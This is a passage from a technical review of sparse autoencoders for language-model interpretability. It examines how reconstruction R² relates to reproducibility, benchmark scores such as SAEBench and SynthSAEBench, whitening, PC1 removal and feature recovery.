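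PC1 explains only part of the disagreement. When Delisle and Tan removed it before training, at least 73% of the top 50 latents were shared in the affected models, but the figure for all latents stayed between 44% and 68%. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and others found that latents that fail to reappear between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they lie in small groups of dimensions that do reappear. The SAEs may therefore capture the same important part of the activation space but divide it into different directions.

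Two SAEs can disagree even if every latent in both is correct. If a layer had 50,000 features and each SAE found a random 15,000 of them, only 30% of the latents would match. The disagreement does show that neither SAE has the complete list. In *Sparse but Wrong*, correlations in the data caused the mixing even when training started from the correct solution, so many runs could also agree on the same wrong latents.

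To examine how reproducibility depends on the amount of training data, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same. They measured reconstruction by loss recovered, so the results apply to R² only indirectly. With 5 million activations, the score was slightly below that of the SAEs trained on 500 million, and with 25 or 50 million it was generally very close.

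The latents took much longer to match. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with one in the full SAE, once by comparing encoder weights and once by comparing decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training activations | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Same partner, ReLU | Shared, ReLU |
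|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Having the same partner is a weak form of agreement. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent in the smaller run responded to medical words such as disease names, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

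Some of the agreement on partners may also come from how the SAEs were initialized. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started with the same random weights. If so, directions that changed little during training would still resemble each other, regardless of what the SAEs learned.

The 28.9% for BatchTopK at 50 million activations is close to the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found between runs on identical data. The amount of data may therefore explain little of the remaining difference from the full SAE. Comparing two 500-million-activation runs with different random starting weights would show how much agreement is possible at that scale.

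## How R² relates to interpretability and usefulness scores

An SAE's scores on interpretability and usefulness tests can rise while its R² falls. But most of these tests are noisier than R², and some fail basic checks, so a disagreement is not always evidence against R².

### Automated interpretability and sparse probing

Automated interpretability measures whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict when it will be active. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues do this in three steps:

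1. They show a language model some passages that activate the latent and ask it for a description.
2. They mix new passages that activate the latent, strongly or weakly, with random ones.
3. They give the model its own description and ask which of the new passages activate the latent.

The latent's score is the share of correct answers, and the SAE's score is the average over a sample of latents.

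Yes-or-no questions can't test whether a description explains how strongly a latent responds. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared a correct description of each of 80 artificial latents with one that swapped the latent's strong and moderate responses. With yes-or-no scoring, the correct description scored higher for at most 22 of the 80. With their own method, in which the judge ranks three passages by activation strength, it scored higher for all 80.

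Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a latent. For a concept such as positive sentiment, Karvonen and colleagues find the k latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without it, then train a simple classifier on only those latents. If one latent is enough for high accuracy, the SAE has something close to a dedicated latent for the concept. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a classifier that used raw coordinates of the residual stream scored 0.65, and every SAE did much better.

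Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on the encoder, so shuffling the decoder's directions would ruin R² but leave both scores unchanged. Any link between these scores and R² must come from training, which adjusts the encoder and decoder together.

### Results from SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had between 4,000 and 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Besides the two tests above and loss recovered, the suite has five others:

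- RAVEL changes latent values to alter one fact about a subject without altering others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting profession, and measures how well deleting a few latents removes the cue.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents most closely tied to one class and checks whether only that class becomes harder to detect.
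- The absorption test measures how often a general latent fails to activate because a more specific latent has taken over some of its cases.
- The unlearning test suppresses latents to remove hazardous biological knowledge while keeping other knowledge.

The fidelity results use loss recovered, so they apply to R² only indirectly. Whether other scores rise with fidelity depends on what made fidelity rise:

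| Change to the SAE | Fidelity | Scores that tend to improve | Scores that tend to worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher L0 | Better | RAVEL, TPP, absorption | Automated interpretability |
| More latents | Better | Automated interpretability | Absorption and SCR, for most types |
| Newer type instead of ReLU | Better | RAVEL, TPP, SCR, absorption | One-latent probing, at L0 above 200 |
| Matryoshka instead of BatchTopK | Slightly worse | RAVEL, TPP, SCR, absorption, sparse probing | |

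Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest case where better reconstruction does not mean a better SAE. At an L0 between 40 and 200, they scored best on five of the eight tests but reconstructed less well than TopK and BatchTopK. Training the latents in nested groups helps keep general concepts in general latents.

Feature absorption shows how the ordinary training objective can favor a less faithful SAE. Suppose a model has separate features for mammals and pigs. A faithful SAE activates both a mammal latent and a pig latent for a pig. Another SAE could give its pig latent the sum of both directions and activate its mammal latent only for other mammals. Both SAEs reconstruct every animal perfectly, but the second has a lower L0, so it looks better on a sparsity–fidelity curve. A researcher who used its mammal latent to find mammals would miss every pig.

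The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and the advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for these tests.

### L0 as a common cause

Zhang and Wang calculated rank correlations between loss recovered and other scores across 246 SAEs from the SAEBench suite. The correlation was 0.97 with RAVEL, 0.77 with TPP and −0.66 with automated interpretability. Among SAEs with about 4,000 latents, the correlation with automated interpretability was −0.88.

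They conclude that small SAEs must trade reconstruction for interpretability. But each group of SAEs covered six levels of sparsity, and their ranking controlled for the model and the number of latents but not L0. Raising L0 improves reconstruction and the RAVEL and TPP scores, and often lowers interpretability, so differences in L0 could produce all three correlations. The correlations are therefore little evidence about whether a higher R² makes an SAE harder to interpret when L0 is held fixed.

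RAVEL is probably also linked more directly to reconstruction. It encodes an activation, changes some latents, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. As Zhang and Wang point out, an SAE that fails to capture a fact can't change it this way, however well it separates its latents.

### Whitening

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained on whitened activations, in which every direction has the same variance. The evaluation undoes the whitening first, so every R² refers to the original activations. These are averages over two models and several sizes and sparsity settings:

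| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The TopK comparison is cleaner because both versions have the same target L0. In that comparison, only the probing score improved significantly. The ReLU versions had the same penalty coefficient, but the whitened version applied it to latents computed from rescaled activations, so L0 may have changed. A change in L0 could account for some of the ReLU version's improvement in SCR and TPP.

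The paper calls the drop in reconstruction quality minor, but it looks larger when measured as error. The unexplained variance rose by about a quarter for TopK, and the share of the loss that the SAE failed to recover rose from 1.0% to 3.2%. There is good reason to prefer the ordinary SAE for running the model on reconstructions and the whitened one for finding a latent that detects a concept.

A lower R² after whitening can also hide an improvement. When Delisle and Tan whitened activations from Qwen-2.5-7B, total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value, while content error fell by 39.4%. The SAE's reconstruction became worse along PC1, which accounts for 99.9% of that layer's variance, and better everywhere else. Something similar may have happened with Pythia-160M in the whitening experiment, because PC1 also dominates its middle layers. But the fall in loss recovered suggests that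 whitening also made the SAEs lose information that the models use.

### Removing PC1

Removing PC1 before training tests the opposite direction, because it reduces content error, by as much as 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan then trained classifiers on 20 latents for four tasks: film review sentiment, product review sentiment, news topics and emotions. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, including Qwen. Accuracy on individual tasks changed by between −2.44 and +3.13 points.

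A large gain in reconstruction made almost no difference to these classifiers. One likely reason is that most of Qwen's improvement came from a few unusual tokens, while the classifiers averaged each latent over up to 64 tokens. Broad topics and sentiment are also easy to detect, so the ordinary SAE may already have had suitable latents.

Automated interpretability scores changed more than content error did, and they did not consistently improve when it fell. Delisle and Tan measured how well descriptions of the 100 most important latents distinguished passages that activate those latents from random passages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Pythia-1.4B, the score rose from 0.551 to 0.732 while content error fell by less than 5%. The score fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, although their content error had also fallen. When the two language models that wrote and tested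 the descriptions swapped roles, the original Pythia latents scored 0.669 instead of 0.551. Swapping the models therefore changed the score by almost as much as some of the effects that researchers use such scores to detect.

In another experiment, choosing different latents made the same SAEs more useful without changing their R². Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the 50 most important and altered their values to switch the model between "is" and "are". With the ordinary ranking, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. They then left out latents partly aligned with PC1 and chose from the 50 most important of the rest. The success rate rose to 9.0% on GPT-2, 31.9% on Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% on Qwen.

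### Whether interpretable latents are useful

The tests in these comparisons are also substitutes for what researchers want. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with interpretable latents are better for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what a model writes. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and had a language model rate the steered text on whether it used the intended concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

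Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. In a randomly chosen pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, and −0.22 at an L0 of about 520, though the negative correlation could easily be due to chance.

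Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method. The correlation between interpretability and the steering gain from this selection was about zero, so an SAE can score well on interpretability without being especially useful for steering. A low correlation between R² and automated interpretability therefore would not settle whether R² predicts usefulness, though these experiments did not measure R² itself.

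### Chanin's audit

Chanin tested the tests themselves. The first check ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between runs was noise. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level:

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
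| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Computing R² involves no random choices once the evaluation text is fixed, so repeating the calculation gives the same value apart from rounding. With the five-dataset version of sparse probing, by contrast, a researcher could easily mistake noise for an improvement of 0.02.

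Chanin also followed SAEs through training. One set had four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka. No other measure separated them as clearly and steadily as squared error. SCR and TPP fell during training when the test deleted 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents.

The second set had four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested groups, each trained from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the four SAEs that were distinguishable from chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL's combined score and two versions of sparse probing on 113 datasets. On several common tests, a different SAE scored best for each seed.

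These are real advantages for R², which ranks SAEs exactly as squared error does on the same activations. But they result partly from the training objective. Training minimises squared error, so we should expect it to improve steadily. The number of nested groups also changes the objective, so reconstruction should respond to it. A precise measure of the wrong property could do equally well on these checks. Chanin used squared error as a reference for the other tests and did not examine whether the SAE with the lowest error was the best one.

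### Agreement with known features

Chanin's last check addressed that problem with 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset whose features are known. Sparse probing had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with the recovery of feature directions, as long as the concept involved at least one feature that the SAE was expected to learn. The correlation for TPP was −0.03 at its standard setting. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents deleted and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

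The gains in SCR and TPP after whitening are therefore weak evidence of better latents. The gain in sparse probing is more credible, although that metric has a ceiling. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The audit's table of correlations covers sparse probing, TPP and SCR but leaves out R². *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plots R² next to feature recovery, but its main results do not include a correlation between the two. The closest figure is the rank correlation of 0.98 calculated from the eight SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the same dataset.

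As a general estimate, that figure is too favourable to R². Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on activations built from 16,384 features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite a poor R², while Matching Pursuit SAEs recovered them poorly despite having the best R². But in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, Matryoshka SAEs were worst on both measures.

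Differences between the experiments could explain this. Korznikov and colleagues calculated their correlation from eight SAEs of four types, none of them Matching Pursuit, so it can't show what would happen with that type. They set k to 20 and 100, on either side of the dataset's true L0 of 34, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso covered the range from 15 to 45. To score recovery, Korznikov and colleagues compared each feature with its closest latent, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched latents and features one to one.

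Matching Pursuit is the clearest case of R² rising while an SAE gets worse at recovering features. An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents at once. Matching Pursuit chooses the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains until it has chosen k latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the same number of features, which made the features overlap more. R² fell for the other SAEs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its feature recovery fell.

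In a crowded space, some latent usually lies close to whatever error remains. A stronger search can therefore reduce the error, and so raise R², by using latents whose features are absent. Bricken and colleagues had a similar concern when they preferred a simple encoder to a stronger search. R² is therefore safer for comparing SAEs with similar encoders than for judging a new encoder whose main advantage is a higher R².

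Correlated features had a milder effect. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, R² increased and the latents became slightly worse at detecting features. The SAEs were probably mixing features that often appeared together.

### R² as a measure of completeness

Zhang and Wang argue that a good SAE should meet five conditions: each latent stands for one concept, no two latents stand for the same concept, every concept has a latent, no latent is unused, and few latents are active at once. They use reconstruction only as a proxy for the third condition, completeness, because nobody has a full list of a language model's concepts.

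A comparison of squared error, R² and cosine similarity across 610 SAEs tested whether the choice of formula matters. Squared error had a rank correlation of −0.99 to −1.00 with R² and −0.97 to −0.99 with cosine similarity. The signs are negative because lower error is better. Arithmetic nearly guarantees the agreement with R², so the agreement with cosine similarity is more informative. For ranking SAEs on the same activations, the three measures are nearly interchangeable.

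No R², interpretability or usefulness score can confirm that a sparse autoencoder has a latent for every concept. A large reconstruction error shows that something is missing, but the error can be small even when rare concepts have no latents, because they account for so little of the variance.

Reconstruction also has little to do with the first two conditions, as two other results from Zhang and Wang illustrate. They ranked latents by their average share of the total activation. The judge put three passages in the right order 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest (guessing would give 16.7%), so the latents with the largest shares were slightly harder to explain. In the median SAE, the top quarter also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent.

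Two latents in a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M were near-duplicates. The first responded to "the" and the second to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction changed the model's output in much the same way. The latents fired 316 and 57 times in the sample but only 7 times together. Such a pair can reconstruct activations well with one active latent at a time, so R² and L0 do not detect that the SAE has split one direction between two latents.

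### Whether good reconstruction is necessary

Karvonen and colleagues describe the sparsity–fidelity curve as "necessary but not sufficient", which fits some uses of SAEs better than others. If a researcher wants to explain everything a layer contributes to an answer, the unexplained part of the activation could contain the reason for that answer. Methods that put reconstructions into the model, such as RAVEL, also need them to be accurate.

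Someone who wants only a few useful latents may not need a high R². For example, if an SAE had a single latent that detected deception perfectly, along a direction with 0.5% of the layer's variance, the SAE would be extremely useful even though its R² could be at most 0.005.

Steering does not require a good reconstruction either. Wang and colleagues add a multiple of the latent's direction to the original activation, so the SAE's reconstruction error never enters the model. The results from whitening also suggest that good reconstruction isn't always necessary, as do the frozen baselines, which kept much of their probing accuracy with a far lower R².

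What these uses need is accuracy in the part of the activation that matters to them. If a researcher has examples of the concept, a classifier trained directly on the activations can supply a direction v of length 1. The fraction of variance that the SAE misses along it is

FVU_v = Σ(v·e)² / Σ(v·(x − μ))²

where e is the reconstruction error, as in the earlier calculation for PC1. An SAE with an overall R² of 0.6 could have an FVU_v of 0.05 for this concept, while one with an R² of 0.9 could have an FVU_v of 0.8. A low value doesn't guarantee a dedicated latent, because many unrelated latents could add up to the right amount along v. Sparse probing can check for that.

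But a researcher who already has labelled examples may not need an SAE to detect the concept. On SynthSAEBench, classifiers trained directly on the activations had an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, but in that case the researcher can't calculate FVU_v because v is unknown. Overall R² then matters more, because a large unexplained remainder leaves more room for a concept the SAE has missed.
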